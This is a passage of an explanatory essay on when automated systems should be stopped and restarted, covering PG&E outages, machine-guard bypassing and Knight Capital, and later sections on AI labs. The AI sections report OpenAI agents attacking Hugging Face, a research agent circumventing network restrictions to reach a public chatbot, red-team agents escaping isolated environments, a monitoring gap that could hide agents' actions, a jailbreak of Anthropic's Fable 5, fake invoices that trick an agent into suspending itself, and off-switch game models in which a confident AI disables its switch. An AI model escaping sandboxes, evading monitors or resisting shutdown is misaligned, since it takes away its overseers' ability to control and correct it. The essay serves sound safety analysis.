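*Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs in the Electric Power Sector* (Warner, Callaway and Fowlie, 2025) offers some independent support. The study used detailed weather and vegetation data for 25,000 miles of high-risk lines and concluded that adjusting how the grid operates can lower the cost of adapting to wildfires. That conclusion doesn't settle whether PG&E's percentage is right, but it matters more for deciding whether to keep the settings.

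A related PG&E system, which cuts the power when it detects a fallen wire, caused 217 outages in 2025. After inspecting the lines, PG&E judged that 45 of the outages had probably prevented an ignition. Customers also lost power in the other 172, though these were not necessarily false trips, since a wire can fall without starting a fire.

### Is the inspection worth the wait?

PG&E's figures allow a rough estimate of *D*. It valued 12 million customer-minutes of avoided outages in 2025 at $37.6 million, or just over $3 a minute. At that rate, the average fast-trip outage costs about $430 per affected customer, or about $430,000 if it affects 1,000 customers.

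Waiting for an inspection would be worthwhile if restoring power without one had more than about a 1 in 2,300 chance of starting a wildfire that did $1 billion of damage. PG&E can therefore be right to patrol its lines even if nearly all patrols find nothing dangerous.

Restoring power too soon can start fires. Filsinger reviewed reports on 39 ignitions from March to September 2025, and five happened when PG&E restored power to a line that still had a fault from contact with vegetation. In its own review of the year's ignitions, PG&E identified three cases in which a patrol had failed to prevent this.

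An average cost also doesn't show who suffers most from an outage, such as people who depend on medical equipment or need electricity to pump water from a well. PG&E says in its *EPSS Monthly Outages Report* (2026) that it doesn't know which customers rely on wells, except those who documented it when applying for a generator rebate. It also says its 60-minute target is for responding to an outage, so the target doesn't limit how long restoring power can take.

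In a 2025 pilot, PG&E tried to shorten outages when fire risk had fallen. After a trip, crews could check the current weather, and if rain, for example, had lowered the risk since the morning, they could restore power without a patrol. If the line tripped again, they inspected it as usual. PG&E used this method successfully in 11 outages. Two ended in under five minutes, and the other nine averaged about 21 minutes. Eleven outages are too few to prove the method safe, but the reasoning is sound, because restarting into a fault does much less harm when everything is wet.

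In 2026 PG&E is also testing even faster trips on ten circuits, for use only in more extreme conditions. Since faster trips may cause more outages, it is adding sensors that help crews locate faults and planning to have more staff on call. If *T* falls far enough, customers can put up with more trips.

The regulator has been slow to set rules. CPUC (2026) acknowledged in June that utilities can't warn customers before a fast-trip outage and that its formal guidance on the settings had been limited. On August 13 it required the state's three large private utilities to report these outages separately, according to RCRC's *CPUC Adopts New Reliability Reporting Requirements for Large Investor-Owned Utilities* (2026). But it declined to make them identify corrective actions for circuits that repeatedly lose power.

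### When people defeat the stop

Unlike PG&E's customers, who can't switch their own line back on, factory workers can often get around a stop. Ye warns that frequent spurious trips undermine operators' trust in a protective function, which may lead them to bypass it temporarily or permanently. Each unnecessary restart is also another chance for somebody to make a mistake.

Accident studies by Germany's accident insurers suggested that people often disabled machine guards on purpose, but Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) noted in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* that there were no reliable estimates of how common this was. The researchers ran two surveys of more than 1,000 workplace safety experts, as Lüken (2006) reports in *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines*. They estimated that people defeated about 37% of protective devices, temporarily or permanently.

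KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) reports that people bypassed guards on a large scale on newer machines too, often because the machine had no safe way to do setup, adjustment or troubleshooting. On some machines, maintenance was impossible without a bypass. If a technician can find a jam only by watching the rollers turn, and the rollers stop whenever the guard is open, the technician will probably tape down the guard switch. Unlike a warning sign, a slow-speed mode for use with the guard open would remove the motive in many cases.

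The insurers' research institute repeated the exercise between late 2019 and summer 2022. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022), a news item from a French body that follows workplace risks in Europe, reports that people had tampered with more than a quarter of machines, sometimes permanently. This caused an estimated 10,000 injuries a year, some of them fatal. Companies whose managers tolerated frequent tampering had significantly more accidents from it.

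The 2006 figure of 37% is a share of devices and the later figure of about 25% is a share of machines, so they don't show that bypassing fell. Both rest on experts' estimates, not on counts from a random sample of factories. According to DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organization, the 839 people who answered the later survey found it through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, so they may have been more worried about tampering than their colleagues. The surveys also cover bypassing for any reason, so they don't show how much of it false trips cause.

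Even so, the possibility of a bypass can change the choice of reset. Suppose the conveyor from the night-shift example trips 20 times a year. A real hazard causes 5% of the trips, but some of these hazards clear during the stop, which leaves the 2% chance that one remains at the restart.

| What happens on the conveyor | Average cost in a year |
|---|---|
| It locks out after every trip | $120,000 |
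| It restarts automatically | $200,000 |
| Somebody has disabled the sensor | $500,000 |

With the sensor disabled, the belt keeps running through every hazard, including those that a short stop would have avoided. The lock-out costs the least as long as people leave the sensor on. But if the lock-out makes them more than about 21% likely to disable the sensor, and they would have tolerated an automatic restart, it costs more than the automatic restart. The German figures suggest that 21% is plausible.

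### Knight Capital's missing stop

Fear of false trips can also leave a system without an effective stop, and so can neglect. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its software kept sending unwanted orders to the stock market for about 45 minutes. The SEC describes the incident in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order in which the firm neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

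Knight used an automated router to divide customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July, a technician installing new code on the router's eight servers missed one. That server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had counted the shares it bought and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the function. The new code reused the signal that had switched on the old function.

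When the market opened, the eighth server began filling customers' orders over and over. It turned 212 orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks, involving 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stocks it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of stocks it didn't own.

Between about 8 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the old function by name. These could have served as warnings, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

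Knight also had a limit that could have served as a trip. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a maximum position of $2 million, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded it. If the positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed the limit in about a second. Senior staff saw the account growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limits or give automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy, as it was that morning. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

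The engineers had no procedure for halting the router, so they tried to repair it while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers as well. If they had stopped the router first, the same mistake would have delayed the repair but caused no more trades.

A trip set at $2 million might also have halted the router for harmless reasons, since the account normally held several kinds of positions. But the firm lost about $460 million in 45 minutes that morning, or about $10 million a minute. If each false stop had cost $1 million in lost business, it would have taken 460 of them to lose as much.

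Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges in the first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access (SEC, 2013). The SEC concluded that the firm's technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

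## Who may reset, from where and on what evidence

Many automated systems let almost anyone stop them but only a few people restart them. In a packing hall, for example, anyone might be able to stop a conveyor by opening its guard, while only the supervisor has the key that resets it. Designers restrict restarting more tightly because a mistaken restart can kill somebody, while a mistaken stop usually just wastes time.

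Suppose ten people work near the belt, each judging its safety independently, and each has a 30% chance of noticing a particular hazard. If only one of them may stop the belt, there is a 30% chance that the hazard leads to a stop. If all ten may stop it, the chance is 97%. Now suppose that after a stop, each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that the belt is safe. If only one of them may restart it, the chance of a wrongful restart is 5%. If any of the ten may restart it alone, the chance is 40%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It also affects stopping, since ten people will make more false stops than one, but most factories can tolerate those.

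People do not always act independently, though. When everyone is allowed to stop a machine, each person may wait for somebody else to do it. Perez describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

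### Four ways to control a restart

The emergency-stop standard requires people to release the button at the device where it was pressed, so whoever resets the machine is close enough to see the hazard. This protects a colleague who is still inside the machine, and the delay is usually a short walk. An AI agent has no single place to inspect. The nearest equivalent is a set of records that includes the agent's logs and those of every outside account it used. The finance manager at the furniture wholesaler could safely reset her agent from home if she could see all these records, but the agent's own summary would not be enough, even in the office.

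A landlord may want to reset a tenant's boiler from his phone. Annex M of EN 13611, the European standard that sets general requirements for gas and oil burner controls, covers remote resets and limits the number of attempts. Without the limit, he might keep trying because the house is cold, even though he can't smell gas or see a blocked flue remotely. Once he has used up his attempts, somebody has to travel to the boiler, which could take a day or more in a cold week.

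How well a cap on resets works depends on what it counts. A limit of five attempts in any 15 minutes would still let a landlord make 480 in a day, while a limit of five per fault would require him to send an engineer after the fifth. Neither limit makes up for a lack of information. A landlord who sees only a red light on his screen has less information than the boiler's controls use, so his reset is little better than an automatic retry. His reset is more useful if the app displays the fault code and the tenant is on the phone describing what the boiler is doing.

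Some stock exchanges can cut off a trading firm whose orders exceed set limits, or let the firm cut itself off. The exchange then rejects the firm's orders until someone from the firm contacts the exchange's staff and asks to return, so a runaway program like Knight Capital's can't put itself back into the market. The request also puts the exchange's staff, who can see the orders, in touch with the firm, which knows what it has changed in its software. However, the exchange largely has to take the firm's word that it has fixed the fault. The delay may be only a few minutes, but during that time the firm can't use the exchange to sell shares whose price is falling.

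Compound, a lending system on the Ethereum blockchain, separates the two powers more sharply. A small group called the pause guardian can immediately stop new borrowing and some other functions but can't restart them. Only the holders of Compound's voting token can restart them, and this takes about a week, including a notice period, the vote and a delay before the result takes effect. Someone who stole the guardian's keys could therefore interrupt the system but couldn't undo a stop that the guardian had made for a good reason. Users can still repay loans and withdraw deposits during a pause, which makes the wait easier to bear.

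Slow approval can prolong an outage even when the fix is already known. In August 2022 a faulty update to Compound's price data froze its market for ether, Ethereum's currency. The developers identified the fault the same day, but the repair needed a full vote, so the market stayed frozen for about a week. A vote is also a poor substitute for an inspection, because thousands of token holders can approve a restart that hardly any of them have examined, and most of them hope to profit from the system.

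### What a reset should establish

These four arrangements decide who can restart a system and how quickly, but they don't ensure that the restart is safe. A reset should also establish three things:

1. Somebody knows what caused the stop.
2. Somebody has removed the cause.
3. The person who signs has the authority to approve the restart and enough information to judge the first two points.

On February 22, 1983, a reactor at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey should have shut down automatically, but the circuit breakers that cut power to its control rods stuck. The operators happened to shut it down by hand at almost the same moment, so nobody noticed the failure and the plant restarted the reactor. On February 25 the breakers stuck again, and this time the operators took about half a minute to shut the reactor down by hand. Investigators then found the first failure in the plant's computer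 records. The people who approved the restart had the authority to do so, but they had not looked at those records closely enough.

The US nuclear regulator responded by requiring plants to have a procedure for reviewing each unplanned shutdown before restarting. Each plant had to describe its criteria for a safe restart, its reviewers' qualifications and authority, the records they would use, and when they would need an independent assessment.

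Failing to find a fault does not prove that it has gone, though people often treat it as proof. The hospital in Tyler did so when it put its Therac-25 back into service after a day of tests found nothing. Tests of a repair give much stronger evidence if somebody can first produce the fault at will, as the hospital's physicist later did. If a known procedure triggers a fault half the time, five attempts after a useless repair would all be clean only about 3% of the time. If the fault appears once in 1,000 runs and nobody knows why, it takes about 3,000 clean runs to reduce the chance that a useless repair passes to 5%.

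A technician can sometimes remove a cause without identifying it, for example by replacing the conveyor's whole controller. This may be the fastest way to get one belt running, but the owner won't know whether the other twenty controllers have the same fault, or whether the old controller had it at all.

The evidence requirement is difficult because the person with the authority to reset a machine, such as a supervisor, often knows less about what happened than the worker who saw it. One solution is to require two signatures, one from the person who examined the machine and one from the person responsible for the risk. Finding the second person delays the restart, and the requirement helps only if that person asks questions before signing.

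### When the person who resets loses money during a stop

An operator-only reset takes the decision away from the current user, who usually wants to carry on, but the operator may want to carry on too. A company that loses $1 million a day while its system is down may accept an explanation on the tenth day that it would have rejected on the first. The human moderators in California's PAUSE Act would have faced a milder form of this conflict of interest.

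Competition makes the problem worse. In an interview carried by WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that the leading AI companies are racing each other. All of them say they want to develop the technology the right way, but she asked whether the public can trust them to do so with "a competitor breathing down their neck". She also said there is no settled science for making advanced AI safe, so the companies are improvising. Without an accepted test for a repair, a company can more easily choose one that its system will pass.

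A company can reduce the conflict by publishing its restart criteria before anything goes wrong, when it doesn't yet know what they will cost. It can also have an independent body check the evidence or make the final decision. But outsiders have incentives too. An official may face an inquiry if an accident follows a restart they allowed too early, but will seldom be blamed for keeping a harmless system off for an extra month. Whoever controls the restart can also use that control to bargain.

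### The return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government held the power to restart two of Anthropic's AI models. On June 12 it issued an export-control directive, effective immediately, that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from everyone. Anthropic said that day that the directive gave no specific details of the government's national security concern (quoted in Willison, 2026).

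Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company believes the stop was caused by a finding from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all the models it tested could produce the same demonstration. On this account, the bypass was real but didn't give users any dangerous ability they lacked before.

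Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier and reports that it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extremely strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

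On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for a limited group of US organizations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the directive. In a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

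This restart did fairly well on the three points. Anthropic and the government reviewed a specific report, Anthropic blocked the technique it described, and a government body with relevant expertise tested the repair. Anthropic could repeat the original bypass to see whether the repair worked, which is much better evidence than a period without new incidents. But the government did not publish the reason for its order or the criteria for lifting it, so outsiders have only Anthropic's account of the problem and can't tell whether the repair addressed everything that worried the government.

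The final terms also required more than the repair. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, information about significant bypasses, and computing power for joint research. Early access could help officials find bypasses before a model is released, but the computing power has little to do with whether Fable 5 was safe to restart. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

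Anthropic also proposed a way to make such decisions more consistent. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale that rates each bypass on four questions:

- How much more can an attacker do with it than with existing tools?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can somebody find or obtain it?

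As Anthropic describes it, the Amazon technique would score low on the first question. A scale agreed in advance might have prevented the stop, or at least let both sides know how serious a problem they were trying to fix. But the companies drafting the scale would benefit from low scores, so someone else should check how they apply it.

### OpenAI's restarts

OpenAI decided for itself when to resume work after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It had done something similar on a smaller scale earlier, when an internal model behaved in unwanted ways during limited use. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what staff had observed, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under continued monitoring. Tests built from a failure let the company check whether its repair worked.

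The July attack led to a much larger stop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a pause on research runs in which the company's most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI then reviewed the runs one kind at a time. Some resumed under new controls, but on August 18 many involving an unreleased model called Astra were still paused pending stronger isolation. OpenAI moved its safety research to the new systems first.

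By then OpenAI had a second reason for caution. On August 7 it said it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Fortune (2026) describes the policy as a commitment to pause once a model reached that threshold. OpenAI had thus accepted the consequences of stopping before it knew when it would have to stop. But OpenAI also decides which safeguards are good enough, so the commitment constrains its decision to stop more than its decision to restart.

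OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer because it first wanted more evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved as intended and that the safeguards worked. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company started the large run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. On September 1 it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

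OpenAI had tried to recreate the July failure by giving models some of the hardest hacking tasks from the original evaluation and checking whether they attacked the surrounding computer systems instead of solving the tasks. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This is useful evidence about Astra because the same tests revealed the fault in another model. But OpenAI ran the tests itself, and a model that behaves well in a copy of one incident could still escape in another way.

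On September 20, another OpenAI research model got around its network restrictions, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. The agent was supposed to work offline, but when it couldn't find some information, it began looking for a way onto the internet. A security filter blocked its first attempt to contact a public chatbot. The agent then found another route, tested it with a question about France, and sent the chatbot 18 requests for help with its task. The automatic shutdown didn't work, and staff stopped the test by hand two and a half hours after they received an alert. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts, they should have paused it about two hours earlier.

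The incident came 23 days after OpenAI started its largest run, and it shows that OpenAI had not found every weakness in its network controls when it resumed. OpenAI acknowledged that its safety case, the argument for why the work was safe, had relied on the assumptions that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The incident doesn't prove the August decision was wrong, because the agent may have been part of different work and did far less damage than the agents in July.

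OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes this as the company's second pause in three months. This time OpenAI made restarting conditional on confirming that it had closed the gap and on doing more red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards.

OpenAI's testers were teams of AI agents. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws and configuration mistakes that let them escape from isolated environments and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models on October 1. The company concluded that it had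 found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, though there may still be a route that is harder to exploit.

OpenAI disclosed the restart on October 23, more than three weeks after it happened, so outsiders had no chance to question the decision beforehand. On October 22, two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, had reported weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that neither organization had verified this.

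| What stopped | Who allowed the restart | Main evidence given | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5, June 12 to July 1 | The US government | A classifier blocked the reported bypass in over 99% of cases | CAISI tested the safeguards |
| OpenAI's largest training run, on hold until August 28 | OpenAI | New safety and security requirements were in place | OpenAI named none |
| Work on OpenAI's most capable models, September to October 1 | OpenAI | Agents tried to escape, and staff repaired the flaws they found | METR and Redwood reviewed parts of the system but had not verified the fixes |

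The pauses were expensive. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused great cost and delays, and that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. A company that cared only about speed would probably not have accepted this, but outsiders can't tell from it whether the pauses lasted long enough.

OpenAI handles small stops differently from stops to its own research. If monitoring pauses an Astra task in ChatGPT or in Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the task continues. If the task runs in other software that uses Astra through OpenAI's API, it stops. Asking users makes sense for checking whether they authorized an action, but they are poor judges of whether it would harm someone else's computer.

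### What the law requires before a restart

Lawmakers have mostly tried to ensure that somebody can stop an AI system. This is understandable, since Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80%. The missing element was mostly the technical means to stop the system for agents and physical harms, and mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and social harms. But even the few binding stop requirements in his survey of AI governance instruments don't fully specify when operation may resume.

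Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act contains the stop requirement for high-risk systems but no rule about who may restart them or what that person must check first. Another article requires a business to suspend such a system if using it may create certain risks, and to inform the provider and the regulator, but sets no conditions for resuming use.

US law has even less on the subject. A June 2026 executive order recognized the risks of advanced AI and of agents but, according to Perez, did not specify who may order a company to halt a system. It also gave no legal basis for the directive against Anthropic, which the government issued as an export control, so there was no established AI procedure for lifting the directive.

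The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The sponsor's draft of July 13 applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict, suspend or shut down the system.

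The draft would help investigators find the cause of an incident, because it would require the company to preserve the model and its operating data. The government would also have to verify that the company had obeyed the order. But the draft has no clause on lifting an order or resuming operation, and the required inspection would establish only that the system was off, not that it was safe to turn back on.

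A company could appeal, but the procedure is designed for orders that were wrong from the start. Suppose the Secretary orders a shutdown at 9 a.m. on Monday. The company has until 9 a.m. on Wednesday to request reconsideration, and the system stays off in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

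A company that accepted the order and spent two weeks repairing its system would miss the deadline for reconsideration. In Anthropic's case, the first approval to restore Mythos 5 came 14 days after the directive. The Secretary could presumably lift an order once the company had fixed the problem, but the draft sets no standard of evidence and no deadline for that decision. A company that restarted without permission could probably be fined up to $20 million a day for violating the order.

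The draft might not have applied to either of this summer's major cases. It covers incidents such as interference with a shutdown, unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. A bypass that researchers reported doesn't clearly fit any of these. The attack on Hugging Face fits better, but it began during an evaluation, and the draft excludes incidents during structured testing. Lawyers could argue over whether an attack on an outside company counts as part of a test.

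Perez proposes giving regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence needed to justify a stop. The same access would help them judge a restart. Congress could add a resumption clause modeled on the nuclear rules after Salem, requiring a named official to review the cause, the repair and an independent test before lifting an order. The clause would also need to set a deadline for the official's answer, because otherwise a company with a working repair could wait indefinitely.

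## Whether an attacker or the system itself can trigger or undo the lock-out

A careful restart procedure helps only if the stop was genuine and holds until someone completes the procedure. An outsider may trigger a lock-out just to disable a system, or may break into the equipment that enforces the lock-out. Unlike a conveyor, an AI agent may also have its own reasons to avoid a stop.

### Locking out the rightful user

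If the furniture wholesaler's computers lock an account after five wrong passwords and keep it locked until an administrator intervenes, passwords are hard to guess. But anyone who knows the finance manager's username, which may just be her email address, can type five wrong passwords and shut her out. Security engineers call this a denial-of-service attack. An attacker who does this while the agent is paying fake invoices locks out the only person who can suspend the agent.

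NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's technical rules for logging in, allow at most 100 failures in a row with any one authenticator, such as a password or a device that generates codes. The system then disables that authenticator, and the user has to link one to the account again. A hundred guesses at a random six-digit code have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and few people would reach the limit by mistyping a password.

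A program can send 100 wrong passwords in seconds, though, so NIST suggests further measures. The system can make each visitor pass a test that is hard for programs, or impose waits that grow from 30 seconds to an hour as the account nears its limit. An attacker would need about 50 minutes to disable the password if every wait were 30 seconds, and about four days if every wait were an hour. But a wait that applies to the whole account also delays the manager. NIST therefore lets systems use clues such as location and the timing of requests, which could let her log in from her usual computer while the attacker waits.

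The NIST security control *AC-7 Unsuccessful Logon Attempts* lets an organization choose whether the system locks the account for a set time, locks it until an administrator releases it, or delays the next attempt. Its discussion section says that automatic lockouts are usually temporary because of the risk of denial of service. Because an attacker could lock out a user by deliberately entering wrong passwords, designers choose a weaker lock-out than they would for a boiler. A bank card can have a stricter limit because an attacker normally needs the card itself to enter wrong PINs, whereas he can enter wrong passwords from anywhere.

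### Tricking an agent into suspending itself

An attacker can reach an AI agent more easily than a bank card because the agent's job often includes reading what strangers send. Suppose the wholesaler instructs its agent to suspend itself whenever it finds evidence of fraud. A rival could write in the small print of an invoice that criminals have taken over the wholesaler's bank account. If the agent treats this as evidence, payments stop until the manager has investigated. If each investigation takes her three hours, two such invoices a day would keep the agent off for most of the working day, with almost no effort from the rival.

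Agents have fallen for simpler tricks, such as a stranger copying the owner's display name. In *A Live Case Study on AI Self-Preservation*, one person claims to have used only persistence to talk a friend's AI assistant into shutting itself down against its owner's wishes. Nobody seems to have verified the story, but the weakness it describes is real, because if a conversation can trigger a stop, anyone who can join the conversation can try to trigger one.

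One defense is to make the program that runs the agent check who sent a stop command. It could work like this:

1. The manager presses "stop" on her phone.
2. The program sends the phone a random number that it has never used before.
3. The manager confirms, and the phone signs the number with a secret key.
4. The program checks the signature and cuts off the agent's tools.

As in Petrie's chip licenses, the random number prevents anyone from reusing an old command. Requiring her to confirm makes it harder for malicious software on the phone to use the key without her knowledge. NIST asks for both properties, which it calls replay resistance and authentication intent, in some kinds of login. They matter even more for the reset command, since a copied reset could restart a dangerous agent.

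However, a clerk who sees the agent emptying the account can't stop it without the manager's phone. The wholesaler could let any employee trigger a ten-minute hold, but require the manager's signed command to turn it into a lock-out. A prankster could then halt the agent for only ten minutes at a time, and the log would record whose account he used.

A lock-out that blocks less also gives an attacker less to gain. NIST's rule disables one authenticator but lets the user log in with another. The wholesaler's agent could likewise hold payments only to the supplier whose invoice looked suspicious. A rival posing as a supplier would then block only his own fake invoice.

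The best defense is a trigger that the attacker can't reach. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, an opinion piece for network operators, Tsipursky argues that an agent should treat an outside document as data, never as a source of authority. The wholesaler could have the agent stop automatically when the bank's own records show, for instance, more than $20,000 in payments to new accounts in a day. Small print can't change those records directly. An attacker could still send enough convincing fake invoices to exceed the limit, but then the wholesaler would want the agent to stop.

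### Triton, an attack on the safety system

In August 2017 some of the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia detected an internal fault and went to their safe state, which shut the plant down. These controllers are meant to stop the plant when a pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. Investigators found that intruders had installed malicious software, later named Triton, designed for that type of controller. The security company FireEye, which made the case public that December, thought the intruders were developing the ability to cause physical damage and had probably shut the plant down by accident.

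The designers built the controllers to stop the plant when they detected certain faults in themselves. If the controllers had kept the plant running despite the fault, it might have run for months with a safety system that attackers could alter. The shutdown protected the workers and gave someone a reason to investigate.

However, nobody found the intruders until the plant had stopped twice. By later accounts, it had also tripped in June. Engineers examined the equipment then, found nothing wrong and put it back into service. The hospital in Tyler had made the same mistake with its Therac-25. When a safety controller trips, engineers should probably consider an attack as well as a broken part.

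Shutting down on a fault is a limited defense because it reveals only the interference that the controller can detect. More careful intruders might have disabled the protection without causing a shutdown. It also helps an attacker who only wants to halt production, since he just has to cause a fault. A plant can accept that risk because a false shutdown costs money, while a disabled safety system can kill people. The controllers also had a physical key switch that can block reprogramming and cannot be turned remotely. Their maker, Schneider Electric, advises customers to leave it in the blocking position.

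Likewise, if the wholesaler's software can't read the record of whether an agent is suspended, it should not launch that agent. Otherwise, someone could undo the lock-out by deleting the record file.

### The off-switch game

An AI agent might undo a stop on its own, because almost any task gives it a reason to keep running, even if it has no survival instinct. For example, an agent that has to pay 100 invoices can't pay them while it is off.

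Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* when an agent would choose to leave its off switch working. In their game, a robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but isn't sure what that is.

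Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth +1 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −1.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2 on average.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 if the human knows which case it is, because she allows the good action and blocks the bad one.

The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch working. The gain of 0.4 comes entirely from the human's knowledge. If she flipped a coin instead, waiting would be worth only 0.1, and the robot would do better to act.

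Real people are neither perfectly informed nor random. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e* in either case, waiting is worth 0.6 − *e*, so it beats acting only while *e* is below 40%. A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a human who never errs | Human error rate above which acting is better |
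|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.1% |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0% |

In the last row, the robot is certain and gains nothing from asking, so any chance of a human mistake gives it a reason to disable the switch. Sometimes that is reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to show a big red off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. But disabling the switch is dangerous if the robot is just as certain and turns out to be wrong.

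Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, also found that the robot must be uncertain about the human's preferences if it is to leave the switch alone. The human in their model is more realistic, because she sometimes can't tell two similar options apart. The robot learns what she wants from her choices, such as between two risotto recipes.

Designers can't solve the problem just by making the robot as uncertain as possible about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerated uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. They also left out the possibility that the robot could learn what the human wants from sources other than her. In that case, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

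The robot may also know things that the human doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an AI helps somebody delete files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has a piece of code written for one version or the other, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

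| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human can decide based only on which version she has. She refuses on 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on 2.0, where it is worth +2. This policy is worth 1 on average over all four cases. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. So an AI may act without asking even when it wants exactly what the human wants and she is perfectly rational.

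In this model, the AI can always defer if the human can see everything it sees. But Garber and colleagues found cases where giving the human somewhat more information, or the AI somewhat less, made the AI defer less often. So better logs for the finance manager don't guarantee that an agent will wait for her, though they are worth having for other reasons.

### Learning from interruptions

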